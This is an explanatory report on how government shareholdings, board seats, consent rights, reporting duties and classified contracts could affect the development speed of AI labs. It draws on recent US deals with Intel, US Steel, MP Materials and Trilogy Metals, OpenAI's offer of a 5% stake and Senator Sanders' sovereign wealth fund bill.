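# How government board seats, reporting duties and classified work affect the speed of an AI company

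## What can a government ask for when it invests in an AI company?

A government investor is a state or state-controlled fund that holds shares in a company or a right to acquire them. Governments have long owned railways and oil companies, and in crises they have rescued banks and carmakers. Since January 2025 the US government has bought into companies far more often, and has done so without a crisis. Jonathan Hillman's team at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, has tracked about 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, according to the council's podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. In July 2026 discussion turned to the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as labs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had suggested giving the government 5% of its shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026)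 described the conversations as very preliminary and added that a deal with the labs would probably need an act of Congress. There has been no public sign of a completed deal since.

A government that buys shares in an AI company can also ask for a seat on the board, regular reports, a say over when models go on sale, and work on classified projects. Shares alone would change little about how the company works, but these conditions could change more. Each works in a different way and can slow the company down, speed it up or have no effect on its speed.

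### Shares, votes and the board

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its holder gets part of whatever the company pays out to its owners, and usually a vote at shareholders' meetings. Shareholders use those votes to elect a board of directors, perhaps five to twelve people, rather than to run the company themselves. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who, with the other managers, hires and directs everyone else. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, describes this structure in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* and adds that only stockholders may elect, remove or sue directors.

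Directors vote on budgets, large contracts, mergers and the choice of chief executive, and in some labs on the release of a model. Managers and researchers make most of the decisions that set a lab's pace without a board vote, such as which experiment to run next, how to divide the chips among teams and whether to let a training run go on for another week. A shareholder who wants to change what researchers do must therefore persuade a majority of the directors, who must then get the managers to act. A holder of 5% of the votes normally cannot elect even one director if the other shareholders prefer someone else.

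However, an investor's voting power doesn't have to match the money it puts in, because a company can issue special classes of shares. Anthropic created one, the Class T stock, for a trust of five people with no financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the stock let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two and eventually three. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Class T stock also requires Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain actions that could significantly alter the business. A government could ask for a similar share.

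### The ladder of investor powers

Investors bargain over a fairly standard set of powers, which run from none to full control.

| Power | What the government gets | What it can do to the lab's timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Shares without a board seat, special information or a veto | Nothing directly |
| Information rights | A contractual right to receive reports and inspect records | Takes staff time, but stops nothing |
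| Board observer | A person who attends board meetings and reads the papers but does not vote | Can question, warn and report back |
| Government director | A board member whom the government appoints, nominates or must approve | Has one vote among several, and can press for more evidence before a decision |
| Consent right | A right to block a listed decision by withholding agreement | Can delay or stop whatever is on the list |
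| Majority control | Enough votes to elect most of the board | Can replace the managers and change the lab's direction |

A government can ask for strong powers without first holding weaker ones, and its powers need not match the size of its investment. A golden share, for example, gives a government consent rights, or a director, out of proportion to the money it puts in. US Steel gave the White House a golden share to win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel, and the share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

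A consent right lets a government refuse certain decisions, such as a sale or a product launch, but not order the lab to train a model or hire a team. Its effect on speed depends almost entirely on which decisions it covers. If it covers only a sale of the company and a move of its headquarters abroad, the researchers may never notice it. If it covers the release of new models, every launch waits for an official's answer. The work created by information rights also varies. Sending a government the quarterly accounts that other investors already receive takes almost no extra work, but the engineers training a model would have to write any special report on each training run.

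The strongest forms of control depend on the size of the stake. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expected a minority stake of roughly 10 to 25% to bring some influence over a lab's direction. They put effective control at a majority of the votes, as in the US government's takeover of General Motors in 2009. The proposed 5% stake in OpenAI is below both levels. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund with 50% of the voting shares of major AI companies, which would be much closer to control, according to *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

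### Owner, regulator, customer and keeper of secrets

Besides being an owner, a government can deal with an AI company as a regulator that makes and enforces rules, as a customer that buys models and services, and as the authority that decides which information to protect and who may see it. It can impose the same condition in more than one of these roles.

A government can write a duty to report into the agreement under which it buys shares in a company, or into a defence ministry's purchase contract. It can also require reports under existing law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts.

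A government can also control releases without owning shares. SiliconANGLE reported that in mid-2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models and lifted them a few days later. At the same time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Tom's Hardware mentioned both the delay and OpenAI's offer of shares in its headline, *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

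State governments had already obtained something close to an investor's powers over OpenAI without having to buy shares. When the company reorganised in 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that a safety committee under OpenAI's nonprofit parent could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors for as long as it held a special class of stock.

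A government customer's leverage comes from its contract. Anthropic sold Claude to the US military on the condition that it not be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon reportedly objected. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who defines acceptable use. A customer can also press for changes to a product, or for a version that runs inside its own secure systems, and a lab that agrees has to assign people to the work.

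How a company can avoid a government condition depends on whether the condition comes from an investment, a contract or a law. The company can turn down the investment or let the contract lapse. It cannot opt out of a law, although it can challenge one in court.

A government's roles as part-owner and regulator can also conflict, because it gains when a model sells well but may have to hold that model back. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in that decision, and Sebastian Mallaby, a host of the CFR podcast, worried that a government might help a company it partly owned even against the national interest. On that reasoning, a stake would shorten reviews. SiliconANGLE suggested that a stake might instead let the White House regulate the labs' research and product launches more actively. Both predictions are guesses, since no government has yet owned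 part of a leading US lab while regulating it.

### Classified work

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked for protection because its disclosure could damage national security. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. With a personnel clearance, the government allows a named person to see such information up to a given level. With a facility clearance, it allows a company to hold the information or work on it. Under the rule of need to know, a cleared person may see only what their assigned task requires, not everything at their level. Some material also belongs to a compartment, which is open only to people approved for it, whatever their other clearances. Two researchers with the same clearance may therefore be unable to tell each other what they are working on.

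Buying a share in an AI company does not in itself bring the company into classified work. In the United States, classification normally applies to information that the government owns, controls or commissions, so a company usually receives classified material through a contract to do work for an agency. Anthropic had put Claude into classified government systems before the public discussion of government stakes in AI labs began. A state could also own a tenth of a company and never send it a classified document. A government might still make classified work part of an investment deal, but the lab would then need the same contract and clearances as any other supplier.

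Cheng and Katzke list a much more burdensome possibility, in which the government classifies some of a lab's own AI research. Work under a classified contract can stay with one team in one building, but this kind of classification could cover the methods the lab's ordinary models depend on.

### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke call the gradual build-up of such powers soft nationalisation. The state uses a wide range of policy levers to increase its control of a private industry without taking full ownership. They predicted that Washington would use one lever after another as its security worries grew, and would turn to total nationalisation, in which the state takes over a company outright, only as a last resort. They sorted the levers into thirteen sets, which include permanent government liaisons inside the labs, clearances for key researchers, limits on computing power, board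 seats and golden shares. Their case was partly practical, since some of the labs sit inside companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and a takeover would remove the competition that many policymakers credit for America's lead. They also thought that the government could get most of what it wanted more cheaply by other means.

The forecast is loosely defined. Its list of levers includes share purchases and extends to a full buyout, so nearly any increase in government involvement with the labs would seem to confirm it. A commenter on the essay objected that if the US government became very concerned about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), it would find a way round the legal and economic obstacles. A co-author replied that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as over cybersecurity,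 weapons development and China's access to the technology. The government could have those with little or no ownership, so it is unclear what shares would add.

Events in 2026 fit that answer fairly well. The June 2026 executive order rejected a licensing system for advanced models and set up a voluntary 30-day process for labs to give the government access before release. The Cairo Review calls the result state access without formal state control, and reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access whatever the order's wording. Its judgement that soft nationalisation is "already underway" is one commentator's reading, but the government did issue the order and intervene over releases, and it didn't need a stake in a company to do either.

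An investor can also hold a passive stake, which gives it ownership without control. Even formal powers may go unused. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has the sole right to appoint and remove the company's directors, but Transformer noted that the two boards were nearly identical and that the nonprofit's members largely deferred to Sam Altman, the chief executive.

### What it means to slow a lab down

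Development speed is how fast a lab turns staff time and computing power into better models. Its two parts are research progress, which is the rate at which staff find better methods, and the time to finish a model, which runs from the decision to build it until the lab judges it ready. Development speed doesn't include the time to release, which is the wait from then until customers can use the model, so a lab can develop models quickly and still release them slowly.

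A government's conditions can separately affect research, the completion of a model and its release. A review window, the period in which a government examines a model before wider release, begins when the model is finished or nearly so. When US officials restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in mid-2026, the developer had already judged the model ready, so the direct effect was on users' access to it. A rule that keeps two research teams from talking could hold back research for years without delaying the launch of any finished model. A new reporting duty might take engineers away from a training run and delay the model's completion.

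A government review slows a lab more if staff must wait for the result before starting the next model. Suppose a lab finishes a model every 180 days and the government then reviews each one for 30 days. If the staff start the next model during the review, each release comes 30 days later, but the lab still finishes a model every 180 days. If they have to wait, the interval grows to 210 days, and the lab finishes six models in the time it would otherwise have finished seven. Most real cases will fall between the two, because a review occupies some of the staff and a late launch delays revenue that would have paid for chips.

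A government can also give a lab things that the lab cannot easily get alone. Labs want official help with chips, electricity, building permits and sales, and The Cairo Review predicts that any closer arrangement with Washington will include priority access to hardware and power. A lab that accepted reporting duties in return for getting a new data centre running a year sooner could well finish its models earlier than a rival that refused such a deal.

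## What terms have governments obtained, and what is proposed for AI labs?

In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a 9.9% stake. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. Two months earlier, the government had obtained far stronger powers over US Steel without investing anything. These and other recent American deals are the best guide to the terms an AI lab might face.

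### Stakes with few powers

The Commerce Department must vote its Intel shares in support of the board's nominees and recommendations, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator. The main exceptions are votes that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The stake therefore strengthens the existing board on most questions, and Intel warned its other shareholders that they would have less influence over the choice of directors.

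About $5.7 billion of the money for Intel came from grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. The government also agreed to pay that sum as promptly as it could and to release Intel from most of its grant obligations. These terms probably sped up factory building, if they affected it at all, although Intel cautioned that the government had no deadline to pay.

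The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme under which Intel supplies secure chips to the Defense Department. Of the recent deals, this one links shares most closely to secret work. Intel placed 158.7 million shares in escrow with a third party, and each Secure Enclave payment releases some of them to the government at $20 a share. If payments fall short by the end of the programme, for any reason, the government gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the rest. If no payments were made, the government would get about 79 million shares this way. Intel therefore has a financial reason to keep the programme going, but it had taken on the defence work before the government became a shareholder.

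Another term of the agreement works almost like a veto on selling Intel's foundry business, the part that makes chips for other companies. The government holds warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at a fixed price of $20 each, but it can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of that business. In August 2026 Intel offered new shares at $95, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). At that price the warrants would be worth about $18 billion to the government, at the expense of Intel's other owners. The board can still sell the foundry business, but a sale would be very expensive. The offering also increased the total number of shares, so the 9.9% figure for the government's holding applies to 2025 and is no longer current.

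The Commerce Department used the CHIPS Act again on 21 May 2026, when it signed letters of intent to give nine quantum computing companies $2.013 billion (Department of Commerce, 2026). IBM was to receive $1 billion and GlobalFoundries $375 million, according to Manufacturing Dive. In return, the government would get a "minority, non-controlling equity stake in each company", according to NIST (2026), the department's standards agency. The government's stake in GlobalFoundries would be about 1%, and it did not disclose the size of the other stakes, according to SiliconANGLE's *US issues $2B+ in grants to IBM, others for quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

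Five of the nine companies signed final awards in September, and Global Trade Alert's *United States of America* (2026) records an equity stake as in force from 13 November. The term "non-controlling" rules out a majority holding but does not specify whether the government also gets an observer or regular reports.

### Vetoes and directors

MP Materials, the leading American producer of the rare earth metals used in powerful magnets, accepted more restrictions. In July 2025 the Defense Department bought $400 million of its preferred stock, which together with a warrant came to 15% of the company. The department also lent it $150 million, guaranteed a minimum price for its main products for ten years and promised to secure buyers for every magnet from a planned factory.

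*Inside the MP Materials Deal*, by Mason, Sainz and colleagues, lists what the company gave in return. It needs the department's consent to nominate a foreign citizen to its board and to enter certain share or asset transactions. It also had to end its share buybacks and stop selling to certain foreign trading partners. The list contains no government director and no special reporting duty. These conditions restrict who may own, direct or buy from the company, but not how it runs its mine and factories. The government's money was meant to get a factory built faster, and it seems to have attracted more funding. Two financial institutions reportedly committed $1 billion for the factory's construction, and Apple signed a $500 million supply agreement a few days after the deal was announced.

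The US government obtained its golden share in US Steel because it had the power to block the company's nearly $15 billion takeover by Nippon Steel of Japan. The share lets the president veto plant closures, a move of the headquarters from Pittsburgh, a change of name, or a transfer of production or jobs abroad, Fortune (2025) reported. The company's charter names Donald Trump and requires his consent, or that of someone he designates, while he is president. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold the power, according to Spotlight PA (2025).

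The golden share also lets the government appoint one director. S&P Global reported that the companies described this director as independent when they announced the deal. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the seat to David Shapiro, chief counsel of an investment office in the Commerce Department, and the consent rights to William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department. Unless Trump decides otherwise, each man keeps his role for as long as he works for the government. In company law "independent" usually means independent of the managers, so a serving official may well qualify. But Shapiro works in the same department as Kimmitt, who holds the vetoes, and the two probably share information at times.

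The smallest of these deals, with Trilogy Metals, has the longest list of conditions. Trilogy is a Canadian company that hopes to mine copper and other metals in Alaska through Ambler Metals, a joint venture with the mining company South32. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a $35.6 million investment for 10% of Trilogy and warrants for a further 7.5%. Trilogy Metals' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) dates the signing to 28 August 2026, with completion still dependent on South32 selling shares and on stock exchange approval.

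Until 6 October 2028 the department may name one person to Trilogy's board, who must be an independent third party. That wording appears to exclude an official like Shapiro. The department may also send an observer to board meetings while it owns at least eight million shares, so the observer could outlast the director by many years. Trilogy needs written approval to borrow more than $1 billion in total before 2029. Its shares were worth about $650 million, so the limit may not matter until it starts building a mine.

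Most of the other duties fall on the joint venture, Ambler Metals. It must send the department quarterly and annual accounts, let the department inspect its books, and receive department representatives at its head office. Within 90 days it must also have a security plan to control sensitive technology and technical data. The department must approve the plan, which is then reviewed every year. If investors that the agreement classes as "restricted" come to hold 10% of Trilogy or South32, the department may send in a special representative who could block certain decisions and break ties, but only for reasons of national security.

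| Company and date | Money and stake | Board | Information | Consent rights | Link to secret or security work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel, June 2025 | No money; a golden share | One director | Government monitors a national security agreement | Headquarters, name, plant closures, moving jobs or production abroad | None known |
| MP Materials, July 2025 | $400 million; 15% including a warrant | No seat listed | None listed | Foreign board nominees; certain share and asset transactions | Magnets for defence customers |
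| Intel, August 2025 | $8.9 billion; 9.9%, plus conditional warrants | None; government votes with the board | None | None | Some shares depend on Secure Enclave payments |
| Nine quantum companies, May 2026 | $2.013 billion in total; about 1% of GlobalFoundries, other stakes undisclosed | Unclear; stakes are "non-controlling" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trilogy Metals, August 2026 (signed) | $35.6 million; 10%, plus warrants for 7.5% | One independent nominee until October 2028; one observer | Accounts, inspections and audits | Borrowing above $1 billion; some dealings with restricted investors | Security plan for technical data |

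### OpenAI's offer of 5%

The idea of a public stake in AI labs came partly from OpenAI, which in April 2026 proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a share in the growth that AI brings. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had been pitching a government stake to officials in private well before Senator Sanders took up the subject. Sanders announced his own plan at the start of June. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and said of the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution."

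Trump was discussing voluntary stakes, while Sanders proposed a compulsory tax, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. The article described Trump's interest as a search for profit and put the value of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion.

The 5% figure became public at the start of July, in a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised for CTV News. OpenAI's executives had suggested that each leading American AI company put 5% of its shares into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which is state-owned, began with oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Altman had discussed the idea with Trump, the commerce secretary and the treasury secretary, and had spoken to Sanders. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree. If they did, the government would have no reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals, though it would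 still profit from the industry as a whole.

*When the State Joins the Cap Table* (Iqbal, 2026) calculates that a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. That is nearly five times what the government agreed to pay for its Intel shares. Under the reported plan, though, the labs would give the government the shares for free. They would get no money from the stake to buy chips or build data centres, so any gain in speed would have to come from easier treatment by regulators or from help with things such as power and permits. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a political move to win favour with the administration.

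Reuters' account mentions no board seat, reporting duty or veto. Ordinary shares would bring little control over OpenAI, since its nonprofit parent alone appoints the directors. Unless the parties added further terms, the government would have little more than a financial interest. Other countries might still demand similar arrangements in exchange for access to their markets, an analyst at the research firm Forrester told Reuters. Intel, which made 76% of its 2024 sales outside the United States, had already warned investors that government ownership could bring extra regulation in other countries.

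Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House as of early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The company doesn't seem to object to sharing the gains, since it has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI and payments to Americans funded by taxes on the industry. A tax would raise public money without making the government a shareholder.

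### Who could authorise a stake?

The government used the CHIPS Act for its deals with Intel and the quantum companies, taking shares in return for money that Congress had already approved for the chip industry. OpenAI's offer involves no such grant, which is one reason to expect that a deal would need a new law. Trump's 2025 order called for a national wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). If he is right, even a lab that wanted to give its shares to an Alaska-style fund would have to wait for Congress to set one up.

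The government might instead try the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon used for MP Materials. Mason and colleagues explain that before the government can make purchase commitments under the act, the president must find that domestic industry cannot otherwise meet demand for a critical material or technology in time. That finding would be hard to justify for OpenAI, which secured $122 billion of committed capital in its March financing round. The existing deals also carry some legal risk. Intel told investors that a court, Congress or the executive branch could later decide that all or part of its agreement was unauthorised.

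### What the Sanders bill would require

Sanders would settle the question of authority by statute. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would tax AI companies in shares instead of cash. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, so it matters mainly as the most detailed public plan for government control of AI labs.

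The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. The bill counts data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as AI businesses, along with developing or selling any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Each company would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own half of the total, and would receive nothing in return. A company with 100 shares would therefore create another 100 and hand them over, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains.

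The rule would also apply to shares issued later. Labs pay their researchers partly in stock, and for every share a lab gave an employee, it would have to give another to the government. Each grant would dilute the other owners about twice as much as it does now, which might lead labs to grant less stock.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares and cast their votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's approval, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the Speaker of the House's lists. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One seat would go to a person with experience in AI, another to a representative of labour and a third to a representative of public safety or national security.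 Nobody who had worked for an AI company in the previous two years could serve.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders had promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board", but his bill does not guarantee this. It tells the commission to use its votes to elect "the largest number" of representatives to each board that its shares allow. His office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, mentions voting shares but not board seats.

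With exactly half of the votes, the commission could win more or fewer than half of the board seats. It could also block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholders. American companies often elect directors by plurality, so the candidates with the most votes win. If the other shareholders split their votes or didn't vote, the commission could fill every seat up for election. If they all voted for the same opposing candidates, they could force a tie.

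The bill's effect on labs with special classes of shares is even harder to predict. It requires companies to hand over shares of every class in proportion, so on a plain reading the government would get as much of Anthropic's Class T stock as the trust that now holds it. Neither could then choose the directors elected by that stock over the other's objection. The draft also contradicts itself by barring commissioners from company boards while requiring an annual report on what commissioners do as directors of AI companies.

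The commission's representatives would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. The American Action Forum objects that directors with one shared agenda could end up coordinating rival labs, although the bill forbids the commission to use its votes that way. The bill gives the commission no direct veto over a training run or a model release, although Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The commission would have to act through the directors, and only on matters that reached the board.

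A less noticed part of the bill might disrupt the labs sooner. Any company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them completely, with no shared officers or directors, no loans between them and no joint ventures. Google's AI researchers, for example, work inside a company that earns most of its money from advertising. The split would cut them off from that company's funds and managers before the commission had voted on anything.

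### How often control comes with the shares

Among the four deals whose terms are known in some detail, three gave the government consent rights and two gave it the right to choose a director. Only Intel's deal included neither. Four deals are too few to establish a general rate, and companies with unusual terms probably attract more attention. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that by June 2026 the government held some kind of stake in roughly 20 companies. If most of the others resemble the quantum awards as officials describe them, small holdings without control are the norm.

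The government agreed to pay 250 times as much for its Intel shares as for its stake in Trilogy, but got fewer rights. Its powers may depend more on how badly each company needed something that only the government could give than on how much it invested. Intel had already won its grants, while US Steel and Nippon Steel could not complete their merger without the government's approval. Trilogy's mines depend on a 211-mile road that needs permits and financing, and the government has promised to help with the financing. If so, a lab that needs official permission to release a model would have a bargaining position closer to US Steel's than to Intel's.

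The known consent rights cover foreign owners, factory closures, moves abroad and large debts, but not research programmes or product launches. A lab could accept most of them without changing how it trains a model. A security plan like Trilogy's would interfere more with a lab's work. A mining company can restrict access to its sensitive technical data without hindering its miners, but an AI lab's sensitive data includes its code, training methods and models, so a plan that needed a government's approval would govern most of its researchers' daily work.

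## How does a government director change a board's decisions?

US Steel and Trilogy Metals each agreed to let the US government choose one director. At an AI lab, a government director would vote on a few large decisions a year, but not on daily research. The board approves the budget, chooses the chief executive, decides when to raise money and on what terms, and adopts the lab's safety policy, including the tests a model must pass before release. It also approves the largest computing contracts, some of which commit a lab to pay a cloud company billions of dollars over several years.

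The computing contracts probably affect development speed most, because a lab can't train a much larger model without more chips. But if the board turned down a data centre due to open in two years, researchers' work wouldn't be affected until then, while a new chief executive or a stricter safety policy could change it within weeks.

### One vote or a veto

Suppose a lab has nine directors, including one from the government, and its managers propose a $10 billion computing contract. If only the government director objects, the contract passes eight to one. The director can ask for more evidence or an outside review, but the others don't have to wait for it. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, lets a board act without meeting only if every director consents in writing. One director who refuses to sign can therefore force a meeting, but the others can usually hold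 it by video within days.

A government director's vote counts for more when the other directors disagree, and it decides the matter if they split four to four. A single vote also counts for more on a small committee. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, so a government that cared mainly about releases might prefer a seat there to one on the full board.

The other directors may also defer to a colleague whose employer regulates the lab and buys its products. American Action Forum warns that fear of government retribution could lead them to change their positions on company proposals. It gives no example, and such pressure would be hard to detect from outside. The pressure could influence the board's decisions even if the government director lost every vote.

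A consent right lets the government block a decision without persuading any directors. If the government must agree to any computing contract above $1 billion, the $10 billion contract cannot go ahead without its approval, even if all nine directors vote for it. If officials take 60 days to answer, the lab has to wait, and the supplier may sell the chips to someone else in the meantime. The lab could limit the delay by negotiating a deadline after which silence counts as agreement.

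Broadly worded consent rights can affect daily research. Investors sometimes ask for a veto over the annual budget and any large departure from it. Labs often learn halfway through the year that one method works better than another, and want to move chips and people to it. A government with this veto could delay that move without any official commenting on the research. None of the known US government deals includes such a term.

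### Duties and conflicts of interest

Directors owe a duty of loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, not to the shareholder who nominated them. They also owe a duty of care, which includes learning the relevant facts before voting. The US Treasury followed the duty of loyalty when it put directors on the boards of banks it had rescued after 2008. According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2021), the banks paid these directors, who had to act in the best interests of the bank and all its shareholders.

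A government director at a lab could still argue for caution. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A director could therefore vote to delay a model because it might harm the public, but not because a delay would help the president's election campaign. The Sanders bill would go further by protecting government representatives who put the bill's public goals ahead of the company's finances.

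Directors with a personal or outside interest in a decision normally disclose it, leave the discussion and don't vote. A government official would have to do this often. If an official from the Commerce Department had sat on Anthropic's board when the department put export controls on the company's models, the other directors would have wanted that person out of the room while they discussed whether to challenge the controls. They would also want the official to leave when they discussed a government contract or a dispute with the Pentagon. The official would miss many of the decisions that mattered most to the government.

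The conflict also affects the official's government work. Unless a waiver or exemption applies, federal law bars officials from taking part in government decisions that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. The official who knew a lab best might therefore have to stay out of the government's review of its models. A government can avoid this by nominating an outsider, as Trilogy's agreement requires, but an outsider will know less about what the government wants.

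Directors must also keep the company's information confidential, so a government director cannot simply send the board's papers to a ministry. The company can, however, agree in advance to share certain reports with the government. If the company has a dispute with the government, the board can withhold its lawyers' advice from that director by having a committee of other directors handle the dispute. Once a company's shares trade publicly, stock market rules generally bar a shareholder that learns of unpublished results from trading on them. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic is planning to sell shares to the public, which will put growing pressure on its unusual governance.

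These limits make a director a poor source of regular information. A government that wants to know about each training run would do better to negotiate information rights.

### When only some directors have clearances

If a lab takes on classified work, some of its directors may see information that others cannot. American rules let a company get security clearances for only some of its directors, as long as the board formally excludes the others from classified material.

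Suppose three of a lab's nine directors, including the government's, have clearances, and an agency asks the lab to move 15% of its chips to a classified project for six months. The three can learn what the project is and why it is urgent, if they also have access to any compartment it belongs to. The other six know only how it would affect the lab, such as by delaying the next model by three months. They can approve the request on trust, turn it down, or ask for an unclassified summary, which the agency must then write and check. The lab could seek clearances for them, but these probably wouldn't arrive in time for an urgent decision.

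The board could also let the three cleared directors decide as a committee. This would be quicker, and Delaware law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's report. But the government director would have one vote in three instead of one in nine, and would need to persuade only one colleague to win. The six uncleared directors would find it harder to judge the chief executive's performance. If the next model came out late, they couldn't tell whether the secret project had been worth the delay.

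The same problem arises when the government director wants to stop something. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign group plans to misuse a model the lab is about to release. The director could urge the board to wait, but could not tell uncleared colleagues why. Those colleagues would have to decide how far to trust a warning they couldn't check, from someone whose employer might have other reasons for wanting a delay. AI labs haven't described such votes in public, so there is little basis for estimating how much delay they would cause.

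### One government on several boards

A government with a director at each of several rival labs could learn all their plans and influence them together. American law already restricts private investors who try this. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time if both are above a certain size (current wording in U.S. Code, *Interlocking directorates and officers*, 2024). *Anticompetitive Directors* (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025) explains that Congress mainly feared shared directors would stifle competition. It cites a 1953 ruling that the ban applies even without proof of actual harm to competition.

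An investor may still break the ban if it sends a different person to each board. Under the deputisation theory, as the law firm Proskauer describes it, the directors act as the investor's agents, so the investor itself counts as sitting on both boards. Proskauer reports that Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, endorsed the legal analysis behind the theory. Several federal courts have accepted it, according to Mondaq.

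The antitrust ban on interlocking directorates may also apply to board observers. Dee Templeton, a Microsoft executive, was a non-voting member of OpenAI's board from November 2023 until July 2024. Elon Musk argued in a lawsuit that Microsoft's links to the board broke the law, and OpenAI replied that the question no longer mattered because Templeton had left. The two antitrust agencies told the court that a resignation was not enough to end such a claim, according to Gizmodo's *Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Gets a Boost From Lina Khan's FTC*. Cadwalader's *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws' Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates* reports that the agencies also argued that the ban covers observers.

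All of this concerns private investors. A court would probably not treat the US government as a "person" under the act, although one individual who sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic would be easier to challenge. A new law that required the government to fill board seats at every lab would probably override the existing ban for those seats.

The Sanders bill would create that situation, so it includes its own ban on coordination. The ban covers any use of the government's votes that coordinates how rival companies compete, even unintentionally. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this, because all the government's representatives would have the same goals. If they voted for a three-month safety test at four labs, they might have coordinated or reached the same view separately.

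The text of the U.S. Senate bill supports that doubt, because it sets no penalty for coordination and assigns no agency to look for it. The bill would make the commission publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but would not require a record of how each representative voted in the boardroom. Experience with the existing ban also gives reason for doubt. Companies mostly apply it themselves when they screen new directors, Cadwalader notes, and Miles and colleagues found people on the boards of competing companies throughout the economy, according to Mondaq's *Don't Forget About Clayton Act Thresholds for Your Directors and Officers*.

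Coordination among government directors at different labs could affect development speed more than any single director's vote. Labs hurry partly because they expect rivals to release something better. If these directors could assure each board that the other labs were also waiting, managers would have less reason to rush. Some people would welcome the extra time for safety testing, while the American Action Forum expects fewer new products. A single government director on each board could do little unless the other directors agreed, but government directors with half of the seats could block a launch that came to a vote.

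### Evidence from banks, carmakers and German companies

The closest evidence on government-appointed directors comes from the bank rescues that began in October 2008. The US Treasury put about $205 billion into 707 banks, mostly by buying preferred shares that paid a quarterly dividend. If a bank missed six dividends, the Treasury could appoint up to two voting directors. It appointed 26 directors, at only 16 of the 162 banks that reached that point.

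Banks tried hard to avoid these directors. Mücke and colleagues measured how quickly missed payments built up. A bank that skipped every payment would add one per quarter. Banks that had missed one to three payments added almost 0.8 per quarter on average, but those that had missed five, one short of the limit, added only 0.42. Once they had missed six, the average rose again to 0.77. After five missed payments the Treasury could also ask to send an observer, but the banks could refuse, and several did.

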